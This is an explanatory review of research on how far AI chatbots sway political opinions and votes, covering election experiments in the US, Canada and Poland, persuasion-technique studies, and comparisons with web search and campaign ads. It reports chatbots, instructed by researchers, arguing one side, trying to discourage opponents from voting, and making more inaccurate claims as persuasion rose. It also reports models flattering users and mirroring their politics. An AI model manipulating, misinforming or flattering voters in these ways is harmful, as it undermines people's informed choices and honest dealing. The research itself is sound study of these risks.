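| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
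| Canada | 766 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 523 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The last column shows how many more people in every hundred said they would vote for a candidate after talking to a chatbot promoting that candidate than after talking to one promoting the opponent. In the United States, about three more people in every hundred said they would vote for Harris after the pro-Harris conversation than after the pro-Trump one. These are stated intentions, and the researchers did not observe how anyone actually voted.

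News reports agree that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, but disagree about how far the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives 1.51 points, while Czarnek told Science in Poland that the figure was 2.3 points in conversations about specific issues. The study's regression tables support the 3.9-point figure, with a gap between the two chatbots of about 3.7 points among people who initially leaned well towards Trump and about 2.1 among those who leaned well towards Harris.

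The American chatbots also had instructions to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and to talk opponents out of voting, for instance by arguing that a single vote makes no difference. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. The attempts to discourage opponents had no detectable effect.

Lin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This one did have a control conversation, in which a chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Among strong opponents of the measure, the chatbot that argued for it raised support by 15 points more than the control did. That comparison included only 99 people, so the true effect could be from 6 to 24 points. Among people without a strong view, the gap between the chatbots arguing for and against the measure was 23 points.

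### Why Canadians and Poles moved more

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the researchers' replies to referees, published by Nature, offers a tentative explanation. Americans had probably already heard a great deal about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris, so a few more facts made little difference to them. The large effects on the psychedelics measure fit this explanation, because few voters would have known much about the measure.

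Other results also suggest that American opinions were more fixed. In the United States, a statistical model based mainly on people's ratings before the conversation explained 94% of the variation in their ratings afterwards, compared with about 80% in Canada and Poland.

The number of candidates may matter too. By the study's estimates, about 10% of the Americans, 20% of the Canadians and nearly half of the Poles named neither main candidate after the conversation. Poles who planned to vote for someone else in the first round may have had no strong feelings about Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki, so a chatbot could easily change which of the two they preferred. When the researchers asked about a runoff between just those two, the gaps in stated votes rose to 11 points for Trzaskowski and 13 for Nawrocki.

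The difference in topics explains only a little, because even the American conversations about policy produced a gap of less than 4 points. But the countries differ in many ways, and the researchers did not test any of these explanations directly. If the main reason is how much voters already know, chatbots should have larger effects in primaries, local races and referendums than in an American presidential election.

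### What made a chatbot more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. They recruited 76,977 British adults and used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one issue from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot and rated the statements again. They had to send only two messages, but the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

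On average, a conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at first. The paper calls these percentage points, but they are steps on a rating scale. Because the comparison is with a control group, 9.4 is the effect of one chatbot, and the matching figure for the Canadian and Polish elections is about 5, not 10. It seems easier to change someone's mind about a policy than about a candidate.

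Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model went with an extra 1.6 points. Developers' changes after that initial training could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

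The researchers then trained models to persuade. In the more successful method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This method increased persuasion by 2.3 points for openly available models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without permission from a large AI company.

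Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The researchers gave some chatbots the person's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes also their age, gender, party and other details. This added 0.4 points on average. In the Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues found no significant loss of persuasion when they withheld such information. Both results count against the common fear that chatbots will sway voters mainly by exploiting personal data.

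It is less clear how much the conversation itself adds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two smaller American studies that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Written messages can also have large effects without any conversation. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved views on policies by almost 10 points out of 100.

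### Many claims, some of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to "be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques that political scientists have recommended did worse than the basic instruction: appealing to the listener's moral values, and drawing out their views at length before arguing.

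Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions the researchers tested. This does not prove that the claims changed people's minds, since a chatbot told to use evidence may also sound more confident or stay closer to the subject.

The experiments in Canada and Poland provide better evidence. Lin and colleagues told some chatbots, chosen at random, to persuade without facts. The gap between the opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. A referee objected that the instructions were confusing and that one version also banned rationality and critical thinking. The chatbots may therefore have lost much of their ability to reason, as well as their facts. Still, such large drops are hard to explain unless some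 combination of facts and argument accounted for most of the persuasion.

This finding is less reassuring because some of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check more than 466,000 claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims. Accuracy fell when the chatbots were told to use facts and evidence. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims by the newer GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

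| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion (points out of 100) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on past persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Instruction to make up information | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

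The last row suggests that the false claims were a by-product of the effort to say more and were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," said David Rand, a senior researcher on both studies, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

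The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy was steepest in the conversations expected to persuade most. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical method to pick out 500 of these, based on their combination of model, training and instructions. They moved opinions by 15.9 points and contained 22 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate. The averages were about 6 claims and 16% inaccurate.

In the elections study, accuracy also depended on the candidate. The pro-Trump chatbot's statements scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than the pro-Harris chatbot's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate also scored lower in Canada and Poland, though by much less. The researchers generated opening replies with 12 other models, and all of them showed the same difference in accuracy between pro-Harris and pro-Trump replies.

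These scores reflect subjectivity and one-sidedness as well as factual errors. The AI checker reasonably gave 25 out of 100 to a passage claiming that Harris supported Medicare for All, a policy she had dropped. But it gave 0 to a paragraph praising her transparency, largely for being subjective and one-sided. To test the checker for political bias, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the group agreed with every verdict. This makes partisan bias in the checker less likely, but it doesn't show whether low scores come from false statements or slanted ones.

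### A month later

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month after the conversation, and 84% responded. They estimated that about a third of the original change in candidate preference remained, so someone who had moved 6 points would still be about 2 points from where she started. If everyone who did not respond had gone back to their old opinion, the figure would be a quarter.

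This estimate is less reliable than a comparison of the people who got the pro-Harris chatbot with those who got the pro-Trump one. It compares people whose opinions moved a lot with people whose opinions moved little, and the researchers did not randomly assign how much people moved. Someone who changed her mind through her own reflection while writing to the chatbot, and then kept her new opinion, would count as evidence of lasting persuasion. In the safer comparison between the two chatbot groups, about 26% of the original gap remained, or roughly 0.75 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

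A month later, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to name Harris as their choice, but the share who named Trump did not differ. The researchers did no follow-up in Canada or Poland, where the first effects were much larger and so any lasting effect would have been easier to detect.

The evidence of lasting change is stronger for policy opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, which chance could not plausibly explain. In the experiment on college tuition by Chen and colleagues, more than half of the effect remained after five weeks. A persuasive conversation in early October could therefore still affect a voter's policy views in early November, though probably less than half as much as at first.

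### Advertisements, human persuaders and newer models

Lin and colleagues concluded that the chatbots in their American study were roughly four times as persuasive as video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. 404 Media applies this multiple to the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters, which would put the effect of an advertisement at about 1 point. One chatbot moved the average participant by about 1.5 points. If 404 Media's reading is right, the advantage over advertising is much smaller for the electorate as a whole than for the group that moved most.

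One referee advised the researchers to tone down the comparison, saying that after correction for the large number of statistical tests, the effects would be similar to those of earlier persuasion by humans. The researchers then made such a correction, and their main results easily remained statistically significant. But the correction addresses only the risk that a result is due to chance, not whether 2 or 3 points out of 100 would matter in an election, which the same referee also questioned.

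An advertisement takes perhaps 30 seconds and can reach someone who has no interest in politics, while the chatbot conversations took eight or nine minutes and required people to write. So although an advertisement is less persuasive, a campaign could reach far more people with it than with a chatbot.

Testing chatbots and advertisements in the same experiment gives a fairer comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) did this with models from late 2025 and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, with seven models and more than 19,000 participants, and adds that persuasion was stronger towards Democratic positions. Lin and colleagues, by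 contrast, found that the opposing chatbots in Canada and Poland moved people by about the same amount in each direction.

Chatbots may now also persuade better than skilled people. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that models could overtake elite human persuaders because they can produce relevant information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) reported that result in its title. The limit to text matters because a canvasser on the doorstep has a face and a voice and may be a neighbour.

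### What paid experiments leave out

The participants had agreed to join a study and had to complete the conversation to finish it. One referee pointed out that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that real campaigns must compete with distraction and cynicism. Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to hold such conversations voluntarily a "critical bottleneck". Their participants continued well past the required two messages, which suggests some real interest. But when a campaign group in Wisconsin invited more than a million voters to chat, only about 1% replied.

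Participants also heard only one side. None of the experiments tested what happens when a voter talks to one candidate's chatbot and then the other's, or repeats a chatbot's claims to a friend who disagrees. If both campaigns used equally persuasive chatbots and reached the same voters, many of the changes in opinion might cancel out.

The chatbots in the Nature study may have had a larger effect because of what participants were told about them. The study's supplement states that the researchers told the Americans that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards, although Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants were aware it would try to persuade them. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, a warning that chatbots may have persuasive motives cut the chatbots' effect by nearly half. An openly partisan campaign chatbot might therefore persuade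 people less than the ones in the Nature study did, while one that hid its purpose might persuade them about as much.

People may also have adjusted their answers to fit the conversation they had just had, without changing their minds. Comparing two opposing chatbots doesn't rule this out, because the pressure would have pushed the two groups in opposite directions. Such adjustment is less likely to explain the changes that remained a month later, when people had less reason to seem consistent with the conversation.

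Some of these limits could make the results look too small. Lin and colleagues did not train their models to persuade, as a determined campaign might. Voters who choose to ask a chatbot about an election also tend to be younger, and probably trust AI more than other people do, so an average over all participants could understate the effect on them. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian data, trust in AI was the best predictor of how far a participant would move, and those who trusted it more moved further. In Poland, the best predictor was age, and older people moved less.

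The instruction to persuade is harder to adjust for. Vargiu and Nai, who were also among the Nature paper's referees, asked in their review whether it was surprising that the chatbots had been polite and fact-based, since the researchers had told them to be. The researchers also told the chatbots to take sides, so the size of their effect cannot simply be applied to a voter who asks an ordinary assistant to compare two candidates.

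## How far ordinary chatbots move opinions

Most voters who consult a chatbot use one that has not been instructed to persuade them. Experiments with such chatbots have found smaller effects on opinion than most of the persuasion studies, and some have found none. The results are hard to compare because some experiments gave the control group a web search, some a neutral chatbot and some nothing.

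### Chatbots and web searches

After their survey of British voters, Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran randomised trials on 2,858 people. In the first trial, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy on a seven-point scale. They also rated progressive and conservative opinions on the same topics. Each person then researched two of the four topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and rated everything again. The other two topics showed how much the ratings would drift without research.

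People were better informed after doing research, whichever tool they used. Research widened the gap between their belief in true statements and their belief in false ones by 0.26, in the units of the study's statistical model. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, two minutes sooner than the others.

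Doing research also raised agreement with progressive opinions relative to conservative ones, by 0.23 in the same units. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine again added only 0.02. The trial therefore found no difference between chatbots and search engines, but it did not show that chatbots have no effect. A chatbot would probably have shifted the views of someone who would otherwise have looked up nothing.

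The trial also does not rule out a moderate difference between chatbots and search engines. The plausible range for the chatbot's extra effect on political views ran from −0.12 to 0.16, so chatbots could have moved views anywhere from about half as much as search engines did to about 70% more. For knowledge, the researchers treat the range as evidence of equivalence because it encloses the band of effects they had declared negligible in advance, but the usual rule requires the range to fit inside that band.

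Two other experiments had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey gave Americans ChatGPT, Google or no help to learn about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but about as much as Google users. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) compared GPT-5 mini with a search engine on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they could list afterwards or how well they reasoned, though with only 194 participants the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The paper also cites much larger experiments by Melumad and Yun, in which people who used language models gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web.

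The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That seems fair for the concern that chatbots will misinform voters, but less clearly so for the concern that they will change votes, since accurate information can change votes too.

### Why the persuasion studies found more

Kobi Hackenburg, a lead author of the UK trials, also led the *Science* study in which chatbots raised agreement with a political position by 9.4 points out of 100. Yet in the second UK trial, with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to argue for a position or to support whatever the user already believed made no measurable difference. Participants who researched the issues with these versions ended up with about the same beliefs as those who used an ordinary GPT-4o.

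The task probably explains part of the difference. In the *Science* study, the chatbot argued a case over several turns, while people in the UK trials had claims to check and led the conversation with their own questions. A chatbot has little chance to argue when someone asks for a figure and then leaves.

The choice of outcome probably matters more. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued for. The UK researchers mainly compared how far people came to believe true statements over false ones, and their persuasive chatbot argued for a side they had picked at random. Movements in opposite directions would cancel out in the average, and so would the effect of a flattering chatbot that pushed both camps further apart. Their measure of extremism wouldn't have detected this either, because it counted people who crossed the midpoint of the scale.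 The second trial is therefore decent evidence that such instructions didn't make people worse informed on average, but weak evidence that they didn't persuade anyone.

The comparison groups also differed. The control group in the *Science* study had no persuasive conversation, while everyone in the UK trials did some research. If the facts on an issue favour one side, a search engine and a chatbot will both move people towards that side, and comparing the two won't show that shift.

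### The same models with and without instructions

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* now includes a cleaner test, which varies only the instructions, and the result reversed the paper's earlier conclusion. In the first version, from 2025, the researchers asked 1,500 Americans about four policies each. For some of the questions, they gave people access to chatbots chosen for their strong positions on those topics. People with a chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to give the answer that the model favoured. Two-thirds of their messages were requests for information, and the researchers concluded that models can influence people "even when they are used for informational rather than persuasive purposes".

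The 2026 revision adds an experiment with 1,523 people, covering gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. On each topic, each participant talked with a conservative-leaning model, a liberal-leaning model or a model told to present both sides, or had no conversation. The researchers told some of the leaning models to argue their side, and told the other leaning models only to stay on topic and behave naturally. After three minutes, participants said whether they supported or opposed a proposal.

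The models that behaved naturally moved people by −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Instructions to argue a side added 10.6 points. The balanced conversation had no detectable effect compared with no conversation. The paper's average effect of 3.5 points across all the conversations does not apply to ordinary chatbots, because the models instructed to argue account for it.

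This is probably the best evidence that an ordinary assistant's own slant does little to change opinions in one conversation, but it can't rule out a small effect. For someone otherwise equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, talking to a liberal-leaning model rather than a conservative-leaning one could still change the likelihood of support by up to about 4 percentage points, given the margin of error. The researchers had set the smallest gap worth detecting at about 11 points for such a person, but a far smaller one could matter in a close election.

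The models may also have had little effect because their slant rarely showed in conversation. The researchers chose them partly for their answers to questionnaires, but only half of the natural conversations ended on the side those answers implied, compared with 60% when the models were instructed to argue. In a separate test, the researchers gave five newer models 883 political questions from real ChatGPT users and used other models to rate the answers. Their ratings often differed, but they classified between 64% and 80% of each model's answers as neutral. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for all five models, by 30% to 6% for Mistral Large 3 and by 20% to 13% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

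### Two experiments from 2024

Earlier experiments did find that opinions moved. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) recruited 935 registered American voters when Joe Biden was still expected to be the Democratic nominee. In the experiment, 695 of them discussed Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges, while the other 240 wrote their own thoughts on political questions. Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after these tasks.

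The models' slant towards Biden was their own, since nobody had told them to persuade. In a simulated election, 18 models voted 100 times each, and 16 of them chose Biden every time. All three chatbots tested in conversation also favoured Biden, even with Trump supporters.

Average support for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points among people who talked to a chatbot, and his lead in stated preferences grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead grew more than average support did because people at exactly 50 counted for neither candidate, and 24% of them moved to Biden. Trump supporters raised their support for Biden from 8.1 to 10.6 points, but only 4.2% stopped preferring Trump. Compared with people who wrote down their thoughts, people who talked to a chatbot shifted 1.5 to 2.3 points more toward Biden. This effect is at least as large as that of one campaigning chatbot in the American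 experiment by Lin and colleagues.

It isn't clear that the slant caused the shift. GPT-4, the least pro-Biden of the three, had the largest effect compared with the writing group, and Llama 3, the most pro-Biden, had the smallest. Among neutral voters, however, more pro-Biden replies were associated with larger shifts. The researchers describe the writing group as additional data collected to check for other causes, so they may not have assigned everyone at random at the same time.

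The models are now several generations old, and Biden left the race in July 2024. The 2026 result may differ because the models were more neutral, but the way opinion was measured may also matter, since a support-or-oppose question misses small shifts in opinion that a 100-point scale picks up.

Fisher and colleagues used hidden instructions to give their chatbots a liberal or conservative slant. Participants divided the city budget and also formed opinions on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. They mostly used the chatbot like a search engine. In about 81% of opening messages, they asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion.

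In five of eight comparisons, people who used a slanted chatbot ended up detectably closer to its side than people who used a neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a conservative shift among both Democrats and Republicans. So asking plain factual questions doesn't protect a user if the assistant has been given a slant. People also asked for more than facts when they had a decision to make, with 48% wanting the chatbot's opinion on the budget.

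People who talked to the liberal chatbot changed their opinions on those liberal topics, but it had no detectable extra effect compared with the neutral chatbot, because the neutral one also moved people of both parties in the liberal direction.

### Trust in elections

A chatbot can also change what voters believe about the election itself. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a Caltech-led experiment on this around the 2024 US presidential election. "Prebunking" means rebutting a false claim before people meet it. Between October 24 and November 4, 5,432 registered voters talked to a chatbot or read an AI-written article. For some, the chatbot or article rebutted rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, while for the rest it covered a neutral subject such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real articles that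 spread the rumours, including one about "ghost voters" in New Mexico.

The rebuttals lowered belief in the rumours, and the effect persisted when 4,385 of the participants answered again on November 11–15. The rebuttals also raised trust in the election before the vote, but the researchers found no lasting gain of the same size afterwards. Forgetting is one possible explanation, but voters also tend to trust the count more when their candidate wins and less when their candidate loses, which could have outweighed the chatbot's effect.

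The control group also got AI-written material, so the difference must come from the content and not from the novelty of talking to a machine. The articles reduced belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbots did, although only a tenth of participants were in the article groups, too few to detect a small difference. Unlike an everyday assistant, this chatbot was given a specific task. But voters also ask ordinary assistants whether fraud stories are true, and the experiment suggests that the effect of a good answer can last past election day. The experiment did not measure whether anyone voted differently.

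### Agreement that hardens a vote

An assistant could also influence an election by keeping voters from changing their minds. Suppose Ellen, the invented voter, leans slightly towards Ortiz and would have switched to Shaw after reading an article about the cost of the bus plan. She tells a chatbot that she likes Ortiz, and it gives her three more reasons to. The article then doesn't change her mind, so Ortiz keeps a vote he would have lost. If chatbots also reinforce the preferences of Shaw's supporters, average opinion doesn't change, and an experiment that measures only the average would show no effect.

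Chatbots do adapt to their users' politics. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. *AI Pandering* documents a similar pattern, in which ChatGPT adopts the framing of the person it is talking to. People can also arrange agreement for themselves by choosing a chatbot on their own side, as most liberals and conservatives did when He and colleagues offered a choice. (Three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning one.)

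It is less certain whether agreement hardens opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on sycophantic, or overly agreeable, chatbots. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a GPT-4o told to validate their views, one told to challenge them or one with no such instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

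*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 points and raised their certainty by 4.04. A challenging chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points, and one with no special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. In a later experiment, one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, but flattery without facts did not affect extremity. Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. That could make it easier for chatbots to reinforce opinions than to change them, since people rely less on a chatbot they think favours the other side.

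*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that an ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The study gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, ranging from investing money to supporting a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot before deciding or decided straight away. The ordinary chatbot was clearly agreeable and offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap between opposing sides by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

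A more flattering version narrowed the gap less, but it still didn't leave people further apart than having no conversation. This is probably because even a biased set of arguments included something people hadn't considered. That may be less true in politics, where partisans have often already heard the other side's case. Most of the 30 decisions also had little to do with parties, so the study by Rathje and colleagues more closely matches a voter discussing gun control.

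Neither study found that an ordinary chatbot, one not instructed to flatter, made people more extreme. But people who used Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot became more confident in their decisions, even as those decisions moved closer together. A voter could likewise become surer of a choice without becoming more partisan, and then be harder to persuade to switch. In *Hidden Persuaders*, 42 Biden supporters volunteered that the chatbot had mostly agreed with them, compared with six Trump supporters. Many of Biden's supporters had already given him all 100 points, so Potter and colleagues could rarely measure any strengthening of their support.

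### What the chatbot replaces

These experiments give different answers partly because "effect" always means a difference from something, and the researchers chose different things.

| Experiment | Source of the slant | Comparison group | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues, first trial | The models' own | Web search | None detected in political views |
| *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, 2026 version | The models' own | Balanced chat or no chat | None detected |
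| Potter and colleagues | The models' own | Writing down one's thoughts | 1.5 to 2.3 points out of 100 towards Biden |
| Fisher and colleagues, opinion task | Hidden instructions | Neutral chatbot | Shift towards the chatbot's side in five of eight comparisons |
| Rathje and colleagues, first experiment | Instructions to agree | Chat about cats and dogs | Attitudes 2.68 points more extreme |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | The model's own agreeableness | No chat | Opposing choices 0.22 standard deviations closer |

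To measure the effect of a chatbot's slant, the right comparison is a neutral chatbot. Comparisons with a blank page or an unrelated video, which *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* used, measure the effect of the whole conversation. Neither kind of comparison necessarily measures influence on a vote, which depends on what the voter would have done without the chatbot.

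Some voters would have searched the web and others would have looked up nothing. If $C$ is how far a chatbot moves people compared with no information, $S$ is the same figure for a search engine, and $q$ is the share of chatbot users who would otherwise have searched, then the average influence is

$$C - qS$$

Suppose that a chatbot moves people 4 points towards Ortiz and a search moves them 3. If everyone would have searched, the chatbot's influence is 1 point. If nobody would have, it is 4. If 70% would have, it is 1.9. And if searching would have moved people 2 points towards Shaw instead, the influence with the same 70% is 5.4 points, more than the comparison with no information would suggest. (This assumes that the people who would have searched respond to both tools like everyone else.)

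If chatbots and search engines shift opinions equally, as the first UK trial suggests, the formula reduces to $(1-q)C$. Nearly all of the influence then comes from people who would not otherwise have looked anything up, and people who research diligently, like Rikki Powers, contribute little. Experiments that assign people to a tool cannot measure $q$, because the experimenters choose the tool for them.

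A chatbot that changes opinions no more than a search engine does may still influence voters, because search results may influence them too. *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2026) cites experiments in which undecided voters tended to favour politicians who ranked higher in the results, though there is no conclusive evidence that search results change votes in Europe.

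Comparing chatbots with web search is also getting harder. Luettgau and colleagues treated web search as the option without AI, but noted that most search engines now add AI-written summaries. A voter who uses Google instead of ChatGPT may therefore still get her answer from a language model. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,004 Americans in which such summaries affected opinions on health controversies such as raw milk and water fluoridation.

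## From a changed opinion to an election result

A conversation that raises a voter's rating of a candidate by three points may have no effect on the election, because the rise can fade before she votes or be too small to outweigh her party loyalty. Political scientists have studied both problems with older kinds of influence, such as canvassing and voting advice applications, and their results suggest how much of a chatbot's effect might last until election day.

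### What campaign contact achieves

The best evidence on campaigns comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), which combines 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In most of these, a real campaign contacted randomly selected American voters by mail, phone, doorstep visit or advertisement, and researchers compared their choices with those of voters it had not contacted.

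Campaign contact in the last two months before a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The plausible range ran from −0.29 to 0.55 points, and the top of that range is about one voter in 180. Vargiu and Nai cite this analysis for their claim that political advertising shifts votes by less than one percentage point, but it includes few studies of television or online advertisements.

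Conversations didn't clearly do better than leaflets. With the nine new studies included, phone calls and doorstep visits close to a general election had an average effect of 0.58 points, which chance could easily explain. The canvassers in those studies asked each voter which issue mattered most and then made a case for their candidate on that issue, much as the chatbots did in the policy conversations run by Lin and colleagues. The same organisation did persuade voters in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, where it raised support for its candidate by about 11 points.

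This suggests that an effect in a paid online experiment can shrink a lot in a real campaign. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chatbots may still succeed where canvassers failed, because a chatbot can produce more facts than a canvasser and a voter who opens ChatGPT has chosen to ask.

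The choice of discount can reverse a comparison between chatbots and advertisements. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote and an advertisement $100, but they kept only 1% of the advertisement's experimental effect and all of the chatbot's. With the median discount of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per vote. (A "vote" here is one more supporter of a policy, since the experiments did not measure votes for candidates.)

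### Early effects fade and late messages hardly work

Campaigns can persuade people months before a general election, but the effect usually disappears. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that followed this over time:

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after (percentage points) | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
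| Television, Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislative race, 2015 | +5.8 | +1.9 | Not measured |

Only the effects in the first column are distinguishable from zero. Perry's advertisements lost theirs within a week.

Kalla and Broockman think an early message works because it gives voters new information or brings a neglected issue to mind. By the last weeks, voters have already taken in what they care to remember from the news, and most of them decide by party label. In a general election, campaign messages therefore persuade hardly anyone unless they arrive early, when their effects have time to fade before election day.

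According to Science News, Lin and colleagues recruited the American participants for their chatbot experiment in late summer 2024, when older persuasion methods might also have had a short-lived effect. About a third of the change in candidate preference remained after a month, so it lasted longer than the effect of the television advertisements, but nobody has repeated the American experiment in the final week of a campaign.

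In the last week before an election, someone who consults a chatbot may be easier to persuade than the average voter. She is asking because she hasn't decided or has just found a contest on her ballot that she knows nothing about. Campaign experiments provide little evidence about people like her, because the campaign chose whom to contact.

### Party loyalty and turnout

A voter can come to like the other candidate a little more and still vote for her own. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, told Science News that the chatbot "shifts how warmly you feel" about the opponent without changing your view of your own candidate. The magazine reported that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. In the American experiment, people who had talked to opposing chatbots differed in their stated votes by 2 to 3 percentage points, a small gap that could still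 matter in a close race.

Voters abandon their party's candidate more easily when they learn that the candidate disagrees with them on something important. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its position. The group told them that the Republican senator, whom many believed to be consistently pro-choice, was not. The letters changed support by 3.9 points, one of the few clear effects that Kalla and Broockman found close to a general election. They treat it as an exception because the group had to pay for a survey to find voters who shared its position, and most voters don't answer surveys.

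A chatbot may not face that obstacle. A Republican who supports abortion rights and asks where the candidates stand on abortion identifies herself as a voter the answer might persuade, and a truthful answer gives her the same kind of information the letters gave voters in Oregon. This is probably the best reason to expect chatbots to persuade more people than campaigns do, but no study has tested it during a general election.

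Chatbots could also change who votes. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, at least half of the participants had said beforehand that they were 100% likely to vote, which left little room for an increase. Among the less certain, supporters who talked to a chatbot promoting their candidate later rated their likelihood of voting 4 to 5 points higher than those who talked to one promoting the opponent. Among those already at 100%, the difference was under one point. In Canada, the chatbots had no detectable overall effect on supporters' likelihood of voting, and in Poland only Rafał Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to vote.

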